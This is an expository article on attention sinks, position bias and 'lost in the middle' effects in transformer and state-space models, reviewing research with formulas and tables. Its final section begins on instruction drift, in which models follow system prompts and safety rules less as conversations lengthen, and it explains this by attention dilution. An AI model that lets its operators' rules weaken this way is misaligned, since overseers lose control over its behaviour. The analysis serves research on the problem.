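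The largest difference appeared when Qiu and colleagues (2025) extended the context of models that they had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They first trained both models further on sequences of 32,000 tokens. They then used YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotations that encode position, to reach 128,000 tokens. The scores are from RULER, a set of tests for long contexts:

| Length tested | Without gate | With gate |
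|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 tokens, after YaRN | 31.65 | 58.82 |

YaRN halved the ungated model's score even at 32,000 tokens, a length at which the model had previously scored well. The gated model's advantage at 128,000 tokens is therefore at least partly due to YaRN harming it less. Qiu and colleagues suggest, without a rigorous explanation, that the new rotations disrupt a pattern of attention scores that a sink depends on and a gate doesn't. Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same, so a strong sink didn't noticeably impair the use of contexts as long as those in training.

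## Why early tokens influence the output more

Early tokens have an advantage even in a model without sinks. Under the causal mask, a token can affect the output directly, when the last token attends to it, and indirectly, through every later token that has attended to it. The earlier a token appears, the more of these intermediaries it has.

### Counting paths

Suppose that a text has three tokens, and that each layer replaces a token's vector with the average of that vector and all earlier ones. After one layer, token 3 is one third token 1, one third token 2 and one third itself. In the next layer it takes another even average, but some of the vectors it averages are now mixtures. Token 1's vector is still entirely token 1, token 2's is half token 1, and token 3's is one third token 1. The share of token 1 in the result is

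(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61

Each term in the sum stands for one path from token 1 to token 3. Token 2 has only two paths to token 3, and token 3 has one path to itself. With more layers, the shares in token 3's vector shift further towards the beginning:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In a network with L layers, the number of paths from a token to the one d positions later is

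(L − 1 + d)! / ((L − 1)! d!)

With three layers, 55 paths connect the first token to the tenth, 3 connect the ninth to the tenth, and 1 connects the tenth to itself.

Early tokens can have more influence even without an attention sink. If each token in a 64-token text attends equally to itself and every token before it, the first token receives about 7% of the attention on average, far below the 30% at which a head usually counts as having a sink. The first token's influence still builds up across layers, because each layer averages vectors that already include information from that token.

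### Convergence on the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that uneven attention leads to the same result in a deep enough network. They track influence by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers:

P = A_L … A₂ A₁

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the share of token j in token i's final vector, leaving aside the value matrices, which treat all positions alike. As the number of layers grows, Pᵢ₁ approaches 1. For every later token j, the share shrinks exponentially:

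Pᵢⱼ ≤ C (1 − (j − 1) ε)^(L − 1)

Here C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. ε is a lower limit on the weight that any token gives to a token it may attend to, and it exists because the softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. When we trace a token's vector back through the layers, at least a fraction ε of the part that has not yet reached token 1 moves there at each step. It stays there because token 1 attends only to itself.

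The theorem covers attention-only networks with one head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. It also assumes that the query and key matrices, and the product of the value matrices, stay below a fixed size. Without these limits, the attention scores could grow from layer to layer and some attention weights could approach zero.

The theorem describes a limit that real networks may be far from reaching. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ε can't exceed 0.001, because the last token's 1,000 attention weights add up to one. The bound on the second token's share then shrinks by at most 0.1% per layer. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the first token dominates its neighbours after 80 layers, although influence may well have moved towards the opening as a whole.

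Other masks change how fast influence converges or which tokens it converges on. With a sliding window of w tokens, influence can travel at most w − 1 positions per layer. In a text of 101 tokens with a window of 5, the first token's influence takes 25 layers to reach the last token. Influence still converges on the first token, but more slowly. With a prefix mask, the first K tokens can all attend to one another. Influence converges on those K tokens as a group, and each keeps a share that doesn't shrink to zero.

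### Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens

Many models weaken attention to distant tokens, which works against the mask. The simplest method is ALiBi, which lowers the score between two tokens by a fixed amount m for every position between them. Within one layer, a token's weight therefore falls exponentially with distance. Over many layers, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token d positions back is roughly proportional to

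(number of paths) × e^(−md)

The number of paths grows with distance, while the penalty cuts the weight of each path. The product is largest at a distance of about

(L − 1) / (eᵐ − 1)

With 32 layers and m = 0.1, the most influential token is about 295 positions back. In any shorter text, the first token has the most influence. With m = 1, the most influential token is 18 positions back. More layers move the most influential position towards the beginning of the text, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

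Rotary position embeddings, which Llama models use, have a much weaker effect. Wu and colleagues assume that a model relies on the coordinates that rotate most slowly, by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Attention then falls with the square of the total rotation. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the rotation is 0.1 radians and its square is 0.01, so attention falls only slightly.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on small attention-only networks. Each input listed eight items with their labels, followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of the matching item. To measure position bias, they put the same item in two places and varied which of the two had the correct label. Although the training data had no position bias, the networks were biased towards the earlier place, and deeper networks were more biased. Both positional methods reduced this bias, ALiBi's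 penalty far more than rotation.

The training data could change the pattern. When the answer was always in the first or last place during training, networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst when the answer was in the middle. A network with only the causal mask learned to favour the first place but not the last. The mask therefore makes a preference for early positions easier to learn, and a model needs another source of positional information to learn a preference for late ones.

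### Residual connections and the U shape

Real layers add the attention output to a token's vector instead of replacing the vector. In the three-token example, suppose each layer keeps half of the token's own vector and takes the other half from the average. After two layers, the shares in token 3 are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. Token 1 still has the most paths into token 3, and token 3 now has a direct route through its own residual stream. Token 2 has neither, so the shares form a shallow U.

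Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, build their theory on this kind of mixing. They replace each attention matrix A with

R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the relative strength of attention in that layer. Setting λ to 1 in every layer gives the model of Wu and colleagues. They prove that the causal mask moves influence towards the beginning, while lower values of λ and penalties on distance move it towards the end. The proof assumes that later tokens place their attention later on average, which was very nearly true of the averaged attention patterns they measured.

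These forces don't guarantee a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the last token puts 98% of its attention on the middle one. In a continuous version of their model, the middle token ends up with 84% of the influence. So a U shape also depends on where the model directs its attention.

The second main result is that, with unlimited depth, each token keeps some influence on its own final vector if the values of λ across all layers add up to a finite number. If the sum is infinite, as it is for any constant λ above zero, influence collapses onto the first token, just as in the attention-only model. In the example with half mixing, the shares become 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 after four layers, so the U has disappeared, and token 1's share reaches 0.90 after ten. If λ is 1/t² in layer t, the sum is about 1.64 and there is no collapse. A real network has finitely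 many layers, so its sum is always finite, and the size of that sum determines how close the network comes to collapse.

To estimate λ in a trained model, they compare the lengths of the vectors that a layer adds together. If h is the residual stream and a is the attention output, then

λ = (‖h + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖h‖) / (2 ‖h + a‖)

If h and a are perpendicular and have lengths of 10 and 1, λ is about 0.05. The token's vector then changes much more slowly than it would with half mixing.

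### How well the theories fit trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested three mixing rules on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using texts of 256 tokens from three datasets. They measured each token's actual influence by how much a small change in its initial vector altered the probability of the predicted next token. Influence was spread broadly across the text, often with a peak at each end, rather than concentrated on the first token.

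The error is the average distance that influence would have to move along the text to turn the prediction into the measurement, as a fraction of the text's length:

| Mixing rule | Average error |
|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 |
| Half attention, half residual stream (λ = 1/2) | 0.60 |
| λ measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The first two rules put nearly all influence at the beginning, so they are wrong by more than half the length of the text. Measuring influence by setting one token's vector to zero and recording how the output changed gave similar errors of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. In texts of 2,048 tokens, the measured values of λ still gave the best fit for every model, but half mixing came close in some. For BLOOM 7B, the error was 0.14 with the measured values and 0.15 with half mixing.

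Herasimchyk and colleagues did not fit λ to the influence profiles, but the good match depends heavily on their formula for λ, which other researchers might not have chosen. With a simpler ratio of vector lengths, the average error on one dataset rose from 0.10 to 0.24, and for Qwen2.5-72B it rose from 0.12 to 0.48.

The fit is more informative for some models than for others. For models with rotary embeddings, the predictions use attention patterns and value vectors from the trained network, so they reflect whatever the model has learned, including its sinks. For the five ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalties. On the same dataset, the errors for these models were still between 0.02 and 0.15. A calculation without a sink can therefore reproduce much of the influence profile, although λ comes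 from the trained model.

### The U shape before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that values of λ from trained models can't separate the effects of architecture from those of learning, and studies untrained models instead. When the weights are random, queries and keys are unrelated, all scores are close to zero and attention is nearly even, so the three-token example describes a real network before training fairly well.

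For a long text, let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length. With L layers of even attention and no residual connections, the density of influence is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(L − 1) / (L − 1)!

A density of 1 corresponds to an even spread. With one layer the density is 1 everywhere, but with four layers the first tenth of the text has 80% of the influence. If each layer mixes in a fraction α of attention, the formula becomes a weighted sum of such terms, for paths that pass through attention in r of the L layers:

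ρ(x) = Σ (L choose r) αʳ (1 − α)^(L − r) (ln(1/x))^(r − 1) / (r − 1)!

The sum runs from r = 1 to L. The last token has an additional share of (1 − α)^L, which reaches the output without passing through attention.

Chowdhury compared this theory's predictions with measurements from an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99 and an error of 0.02. Removing the rotary embeddings hardly changed the profile, since rotating a random vector produces another random vector. Untrained GPT-2 models, which represent position differently, also had U-shaped profiles.

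The close fit for untrained models is easier to achieve than the one for trained models, because untrained attention is almost even and Chowdhury calls α a fitted parameter. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that a constant α gives a steady decline from the beginning and a spike on the final token, whereas they measured a broad rise towards the end in trained models. They add that, for a text of fixed length, the constant-α model collapses onto the first token as depth increases.

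Chowdhury's description of the middle of the text as a dead zone, where influence is smaller by a factor of order (L − 1)!, fits only the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, the formula's first term, Lα(1 − α)^(L − 1), has no factorial. With 24 layers and α = 0.1, the density halfway through the text is 0.46, a little under half of an even share, while the last token alone has 8% of all influence. The measured valley is also far shallower than a factorial would make it. In the untrained Qwen2 model, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest, whereas 23! is about 2.6 × 10²².

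After training, this ratio was about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the initial bias, and the U shape did survive. But the initial geometry can't explain the tenfold increase, so something the model learned must have widened the gap. Training also added sharp local peaks to the influence profile. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts without separators, these peaks appeared at the boundaries between excerpts in the trained model but not in the untrained one.

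Both theories describe how sensitive the output is to each token. The U shape usually refers to how well a model retrieves a fact at each position in the context, and neither team claims to have shown that this sensitivity determines retrieval.

### Whether this geometry creates attention sinks

Chowdhury calls the growth of influence at the beginning of the sequence the true origin of attention sinks, which are "forced by geometry before they are utilized by the optimizer". Wu and colleagues suggest more cautiously that sinks arise naturally from the structure of the mask, because every other token can trace its context back to the first.

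The strong claim rests on confusing influence with attention. Chowdhury's derivation assumes that attention is spread evenly, so the last of 2,048 tokens gives the first one a weight of 1/2,048. A sink would violate that assumption. In the untrained network, a token can have a great deal of influence without receiving much attention. In trained models, a sink often receives a lot of attention but adds little to the output.

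Attention sinks also form too late to be the origin of the U shape in influence, which exists before the first training step. Sinks depend on learned weights and appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps in the small models that Gu and colleagues trained.

Other experiments changed the sink without changing the causal mask. When the same token always came second in training sequences, it became the sink, even though the first token still had more paths to the output. Gated attention nearly eliminated the sink. BERT has sinks even though it has no causal mask.

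Wu and colleagues cite the weakening of sinks under ReLU attention as support for their account, because ReLU can set a weight to exactly zero and so cut a path. However, sinks also disappeared under sigmoid attention, which never produces a weight of exactly zero. Neither method requires the weights to add up to one, which fits the no-op account better.

A weaker version of the claim has more support. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) argues that the mask makes the first token a convenient place for surplus attention, and that training then turns it into a sink.

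Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, identify a concrete starting point for this process. The averaging that shortens later tokens' attention outputs happens even in an untrained network, where the variance of the output at position i is

Var(oᵢ) ≈ σ² / i

The first token keeps the full variance σ². At the hundredth token, the standard deviation is σ/10. The first token is therefore an outlier from the start, and training can build on that difference.

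To test the link, Li and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with 12 layers and rescaled the attention output at every position. One version multiplied it by √i, and the other by √(i/T), where T is the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Either factor would equalise the variance if attention were even. At a threshold of 0.25, multiplying by √i lowered the sink rate substantially, and multiplying by √(i/T) reduced it almost to zero. The effect on predictions was small and mixed:

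| Model | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.33 | 30.36 |
| Output multiplied by √i | 21.95 | 28.70 |
| Output multiplied by √(i/T) | 21.02 | 30.48 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the initial difference in variance causes the sink. The experiment shows that the scale of the attention output matters, but unequal variance can't be the whole explanation, because both versions of the rescaling correct it equally and only one nearly eliminates the sink. Multiplying by √i leaves the first token's attention output unchanged, while multiplying by √(i/T) shrinks it to about 1/45 of its size. In Llama and Qwen models, that output turns the first token's vector towards the direction that produces a massive activation, so shrinking it may block this learned pathway. The rescaling also stays in place throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the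 effect of the initial state.

A sink could even reduce the influence of early text once it has formed. A head that attends mostly to the first token adds little to the residual stream, which lowers λ, and a lower λ favours recent tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the link between λ and influence by multiplying every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six trained models. The average changes in influence at the beginning and end of the text went in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, though four were too small to distinguish from zero. In BLOOM 7B, weaker attention lowered the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points and raised the last 26 tokens' share by 2.31. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sinks, because it scaled every head equally. A direct test would compare influence profiles in otherwise similar models with and without gated attention.

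## Primacy in what models recall and choose, and whether the sink causes it

A token can affect a model's output without helping it answer a question, so researchers also directly measure what models recall and choose. Many models favour the beginning of the input, but some favour the end, and changing the task or prompt can reverse the preference.

### The measurements of 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023, in *Lost in the Middle*. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. The model saw this passage among 9, 19 or 29 others on related subjects, and the team changed only its position. With 20 passages in total, the percentages of correct answers were:

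| Position of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores formed a U shape, with more primacy than recency. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages. The pattern was weaker or different in the other models. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points, MPT-30B-Instruct did best when the answer came last, and LongChat-13B showed little recency.

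Part of the primacy effect may come from training text in which the most relevant search results appear first. The team had sorted the other passages by relevance. When they shuffled them and told the model the order was random, accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very beginning and rose slightly for answers in the middle and at the end. The U shape remained, so this can't be the whole explanation. Training to follow instructions doesn't create the U shape either, since the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions in MPT-30B was nearly 10 points before that training and about 4 points after it.

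*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) tested recall in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and no training as a chatbot. The model was given up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, and finally an unfinished sentence about one of the people. Its recall followed a U shape, with facts at the start and end of the list recalled better than those in the middle. The Pythia models, which range widely in size, all showed primacy, but only some showed recency. Recency was also easier to disrupt. When ten new facts about the same people came between the list and the unfinished sentence, GPT-J's advantage for the last facts disappeared. Janik argues that models learn these patterns from human writing, whose structure reflects the strengths and weaknesses of human memory.

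Models can also prefer early options when they choose from a list. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT to pick the label that fitted a text, then shuffled the labels and asked again. Its answer changed 87.9% of the time on TACRED, which has 42 labels for the relation between two things in a sentence, and 35.7% of the time on Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank. ChatGPT tended to choose labels early in the list, especially on harder tasks, and asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference.

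However, the experiment didn't separate the effect of a label's position from the effect of its number. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita points out that the published code numbered the labels in the order shown, so the first was always "Label 1". ChatGPT may have favoured low numbers because they are more common in text.

### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 passages on more recent models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. The gaps between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, were:

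| Model | English | Average of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap was 22 points in the 2023 test, which used different questions. With 500 questions per position, a gap of two or three points could be chance, so position hardly matters for the larger models on this task in English. But 20 passages fill only a small part of the context that many current models accept. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that the developers of Kimi K3 report benchmark scores for million-token contexts, but not recall by position or attention to the first token.

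The order of answer options still matters in some settings. Li and colleagues put the correct answer to every question on the MMLU exam at the same letter. After five worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct answer was always B than when it was always A. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.2's largest gap between letters was 2.2 points, but in Chinese it reached 20.8 points even when the model was asked to reason step by step. In English, asking for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples reduced the gap in six of eight models.

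Examples in the prompt can create a preference. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points when the prompt included five, possibly because the correct letters in them were unevenly distributed.

Most recall tests have one correct answer, so a capable model can score well wherever the answer appears, even if it slightly prefers early text. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) instead gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short passages that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. Each pair of words appeared in four versions, covering both orders of the passages and both ways of assigning the words to them. Averaging over the four versions cancels any preference the model has for one of the words.

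Gemma preferred the word from the first passage in all ten prompt designs, but how strongly depended on the wording. Moving a word from the second passage to the first multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.4 in one design and by 5.9 in another. The effect was largest when the two passages were identical except for the recommended word.

How the source was described mattered more than which word came first. In the design that Fitch considers cleanest, coming first multiplied a word's odds by about 1.7, while coming from a recent team update rather than an older official guideline multiplied them by about 8. The study covers only 13 pairs of words, one model and short prompts, so these ratios may not hold elsewhere. It still shows that a measurement from a single prompt is weak evidence of how strong a model's primacy effect is in general.

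### When the end has the advantage

A model's ability seems to affect which end of the context it favours. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B favoured only the end, while the 13B and 70B versions favoured both the beginning and the end. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) compared transformers with Mamba models of similar sizes on questions with ten passages. Transformers showed more primacy than Mamba only in the three larger pairs, whose models could answer the questions reasonably well. But on Janik's simple lists, even a 70-million-parameter Pythia model showed primacy, so the ability to do the particular task may matter more than size.

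Primacy also varies with input length. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work in which primacy was strongest when the relevant material was in the first half of the context window, while recency dominated for longer inputs.

When models answer questions about images with the help of retrieved text, some do best when the relevant item comes first and get no benefit from having it last. In one test in *Lost at the End* (2026), accuracy was 45.2% with the relevant item first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. Accuracy recovered at the end in only one of six combinations of model and benchmark.

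The layout of the prompt can matter as much as any of these factors. Behera and colleagues measured primacy as accuracy with the answer in the first passage minus accuracy with it in the middle. Changing the template reduced a transformer's primacy from 7.0 to 0.5 points. A Mamba model had no primacy when the question came after the passages, but 10.3 points when the question came both before and after. Mamba compresses its input into a fixed-size memory, so placing the question before the passages may help it retain the right one, though this doesn't explain why the first passage benefits most.

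*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* cites a 2025 study of systems that retrieve documents for a model, in which position mattered little overall. In practice, irrelevant passages also vary in position, and a favoured position can make a misleading passage more influential, which offsets the benefit to a useful one.

### Training a model to recall lists

Researchers often discuss primacy and sinks together. Herasimchyk and colleagues, for example, group earlier studies of both under the phrase "primacy bias or 'attention sinks'". But primacy could have other causes. The causal mask gives early tokens more paths to the output even without a sink, and the training data could favour early material.

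Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper is also called *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether the demands of a task can produce the U shape. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order. In the other, running span, it had to output only the last n nouns, with n between 1 and 7, so every answer included the final noun, and earlier nouns were needed less often the further back they were.

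Training on the running span task produced recency, which reflects what the training rewarded. Training on free recall produced primacy, even though every position mattered equally and the correct answers in training were in random order. When GPT-2 learned both tasks together, it recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. A U shape can therefore emerge without natural language. This weakens Janik's argument that it comes from human writing, though real models could learn it from both human writing and tasks like these.

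In the free recall task, all three models reproduced the list almost perfectly, so accuracy differed little between positions. The primacy Salvatore and colleagues observed was in the output order. The models usually began with the first noun and continued through the list, which may just be a convenient way to output each noun once. After learning both tasks, the Llama model was still almost perfect, but it began its answers from either end of the list.

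### Disrupting the layers with strong sinks

To test the role of the sink, Salvatore and colleagues applied dropout, which sets values to zero, to whole attention layers in which average attention to the first token exceeded 0.8. In free recall, accuracy fell most at the beginning of the list, and in GPT-2 it also fell everywhere else. In running span, no model showed a statistically significant change. When the models had been trained on both tasks, dropout completely removed the U shape from the two GPT-2 models' accuracy curves, but it made the Llama model less accurate only near the beginning.

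The sink therefore seems to matter for recalling a whole list but not its last few items. But disabling a whole attention layer removes much more than attention to the first token. The disabled layers may also contain heads that find nouns far back in the list, which free recall requires and running span doesn't. Removing those heads would give the same results even if the sink had no role in primacy.

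A more specific test disrupted attention at one position at a time in the smaller GPT-2. At most positions, this affected only recall of nearby nouns, but at the first token it reduced recall throughout the list. This is better evidence that the model depends on its sink, though the streaming experiments had already shown that a trained model can fail without one. Reduced recall across the whole list doesn't explain why the beginning has an advantage.

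The effect was also weaker in the Llama model than in GPT-2. In another task, the models saw a list of symbols, then part of the list again, and had to supply the symbols that came next. When those symbols could come from anywhere in the list, disrupting the same kind of layers reduced recall near the beginning in both GPT-2 models but had no significant effect in Llama. If the sink causes primacy, its effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

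### Primacy without an attention sink

Models with no softmax attention can also show primacy. Salvatore and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates an internal state, on the same free recall task. It recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly and usually started its answers there.

By contrast, T5 was about equally likely to start from any position. T5's encoder lets every item attend to every other one, so Salvatore and colleagues suggest that primacy requires a model that reads from left to right. However, Flan-UL2 also has such an encoder, and Liu and colleagues found that its accuracy formed a U shape across positions when the text was longer than the 2,048-token sequences used in its training. On shorter texts, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points. Reading in both directions therefore reduces position bias but doesn't always prevent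 it. T5's result also doesn't separate the effect of the causal mask from that of the sink. BERT has sinks without a causal mask, so T5 might have them too.

Morita found primacy in S4, a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed summary of the sequence. The model read a list of up to 256 random integers, then had to decide whether given integers had been in it. It recognised the earliest ones best. Because the integers were random, the effect can't come from patterns in human writing. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, recognised integers from all positions equally well, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee primacy. A transformer made no errors, so its accuracy couldn't be compared across positions.

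In Mamba, a successor to S4, researchers have located part of the mechanism. Each channel of its memory follows a rule of the form

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the channel's memory, and Aₜ and Bₜ determine how much it keeps and how much it adds. A channel that keeps 99% of its memory at each step still has about 70% of it after 35 tokens, whereas one that keeps 90% has less than 3%. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga and colleagues gave two Mamba models lists of simple facts and found a U shape. They then identified the channels with the slowest forgetting and erased their memory at the first fact. Recall of that fact fell sharply in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the same change to randomly chosen channels had little effect.

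Behera and colleagues, however, found no primacy in Mamba when the answer was in one of ten passages. Their results for models of similar size, in percentage points relative to the middle position, were:

| Model | Advantage at the beginning | Advantage at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B (transformer) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | −1.8 | 10.5 |

Mamba can thus show primacy, but not on every task. On this one, something about the transformer seems to help early passages. Attention could be the reason, but Pythia also differs from Mamba in depth and in how it represents position. A closer comparison used two 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 models trained on the same data, one of which had some attention layers. The advantage at the beginning was 2.7 points with these layers and 0.8 without them, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.6 to 4.4 points)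 includes zero. Even a clear difference would point to attention as a whole rather than to the sink specifically.

### Whether primacy follows the sink

A strong sink does not seem to be enough to produce primacy. The sink in Llama 2 7B remains strong even after 4,096 tokens, yet both the base and chat versions showed minimal primacy when Liu and colleagues tested them on texts of similar length.

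Behera and colleagues found that primacy and attention to the first tokens varied together across Pythia models of different sizes. But larger models are also better at answering the questions, which could explain the primacy without the sink. The team did not complete a valid test of blocking the sink.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* measures sinks and recall in the same models, but these have only about one million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Qwen3-1.7B. They learned to find a value that belonged to a given key in sequences of 96 tokens. Each sequence contained four values, so choosing one of them at random would be right 25% of the time. The last column shows recall for answers in the final quarter of the text minus recall for those in the first quarter:

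| Model | Length in tokens | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Recall | End minus beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 96 | 31.6% | 74.9 | 32.0% | −10.9 |
| With gate | 96 | 26.1% | 36.2 | 28.1% | −15.9 |
| Without gate | 768 | 12.6% | 73.4 | 26.3% | +15.2 |
| With gate | 768 | 10.3% | 34.0 | 31.8% | +0.2 |

The gate halved the largest activations but hardly changed the sink. The model without a gate preferred the beginning of shorter texts and the end of longer ones, even though the first token still received about 97 times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. The study concludes that sinks, massive activations and position bias vary independently.

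The evidence is too weak to support this for position bias. Recall was barely better than picking one of the four values at random. In three training runs of the model without a gate, attention to the first token was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, and at 96 tokens the difference in recall between the two ends varied between runs by more than its average size. The study's text also describes the gated model as strongly favouring the end at 768 tokens, but the results by quarter show almost equal recall at the two ends (35.7% and 35.9%). The gate never learned to close. Its average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model of Qiu and colleagues (2025), so these models don't show what happens to recall when gating removes the sink.

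In a control experiment from the same study, only the answer counted towards the training loss. Attention to the first token fell to 4.9%, but recall was 33.3%, about the same as before. At this tiny scale, a model can retrieve facts about as well without a strong sink. The experiment compared only overall recall, so it doesn't show whether the preference for early positions changed.

### The experiment that would decide it

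Primacy doesn't always require a sink, since it can also occur in networks without softmax attention. A strong sink isn't sufficient for primacy either, as Llama 2 7B shows. The GPT-2 experiments give some reason to think that the sink contributes to primacy in some transformers. They can't show how much it contributes, because disrupting a trained model's sink also disrupts everything else that depends on it.

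Training two large models that are identical except that one uses gated attention would avoid this problem, because the gated model never comes to depend on a strong sink. Researchers could compare the models' recall at each position, using the same questions across several prompt lengths and layouts. If the sink causes primacy, the gated model should show a smaller advantage for material at the beginning. If the advantage is the same in both models, the causal mask and the training data become more likely explanations.

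Suitable pairs of models, with and without gating, already exist. Kim and colleagues found that gating reduced attention to the strongest sink in their models by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4, but the sink stayed in largely the same place. Before their context was extended, Qiu and colleagues' large models had similar long-context scores with and without a gate. However, an overall score can hide a change in performance across positions, such as a loss at the beginning and an equal gain in the middle.

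A gate also changes more than the sink, so a third model, with a gate that never falls below 0.5, would make the comparison stronger. Qiu and colleagues' model of this kind predicted text better but kept its sink. If primacy weakened only in the model whose gate can close, the sink would be the likely cause, but if it weakened equally in both gated models, the likely cause would be some other effect of gating.

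## Why models follow system prompts less as conversations grow

A system prompt usually comes right after the first token, in the part of the context from which many models recall facts best. But models tend to follow it less closely as a conversation grows, and their adherence to any safety rules it contains can weaken too. Researchers call this instruction drift. More specifically, they call it persona drift when the instruction assigns a character, and goal drift when it gives an agent an objective to pursue over many steps.

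### Dilution by length

The first token can keep most of a head's attention over thousands of tokens while the instruction next to it loses its share. This happens because training gives the first token a key that scores highly with most queries, whatever the text is about. The words of an instruction have ordinary keys, so their scores depend on how well they match the current token's query.

Because a typical sink adds little to a head's output, the instruction's share of the remaining attention matters more than its share of the total. Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens, and every token except the sink has the same score. The prompt then receives 20% of the non-sink attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, and 0.4% in a context of 50,000. If the prompt's scores are higher than the others by b, its share of n tokens is

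200 eᵇ / (200 eᵇ + n − 200)

With b = 3, each prompt token gets about 20 times as much attention as an ordinary token. The prompt's share of non-sink attention is about 83% in a 1,000-token context and 7.5% in a 50,000-token one. A model can offset this dilution by matching the instruction more strongly, but the score advantage has to grow as the context gets longer. To keep a 20% share at 50,000 tokens, the prompt's scores would have to be about 4.1 higher than those of ordinary tokens.

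Adding a sink to the example shows how the first token can stay dominant while the instruction fades. If the sink has a score of 12 and all other tokens have a score of 0, the shares of total attention are:

| Tokens besides the sink | Sink | System prompt | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | 76.5% | 0.09% | 23.4% |

The prompt's weight falls by less than a quarter, because the sink's large term dominates the denominator in both cases. But the weight of the other text grows almost fiftyfold, so nearly everything the head now adds to the residual stream comes from that text. The sink doesn't cause this, since the ratio of the prompt's weight to the other text's weight is the same with or without a sink.

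This arithmetic describes attention weights, which don't determine how well a model follows an instruction. Later tokens that attended to the instruction can carry information about it forward, and ten earlier replies in French make another French reply more likely. To find out whether dilution makes models follow instructions less, researchers have to test what models write.

### Two chatbots in conversation

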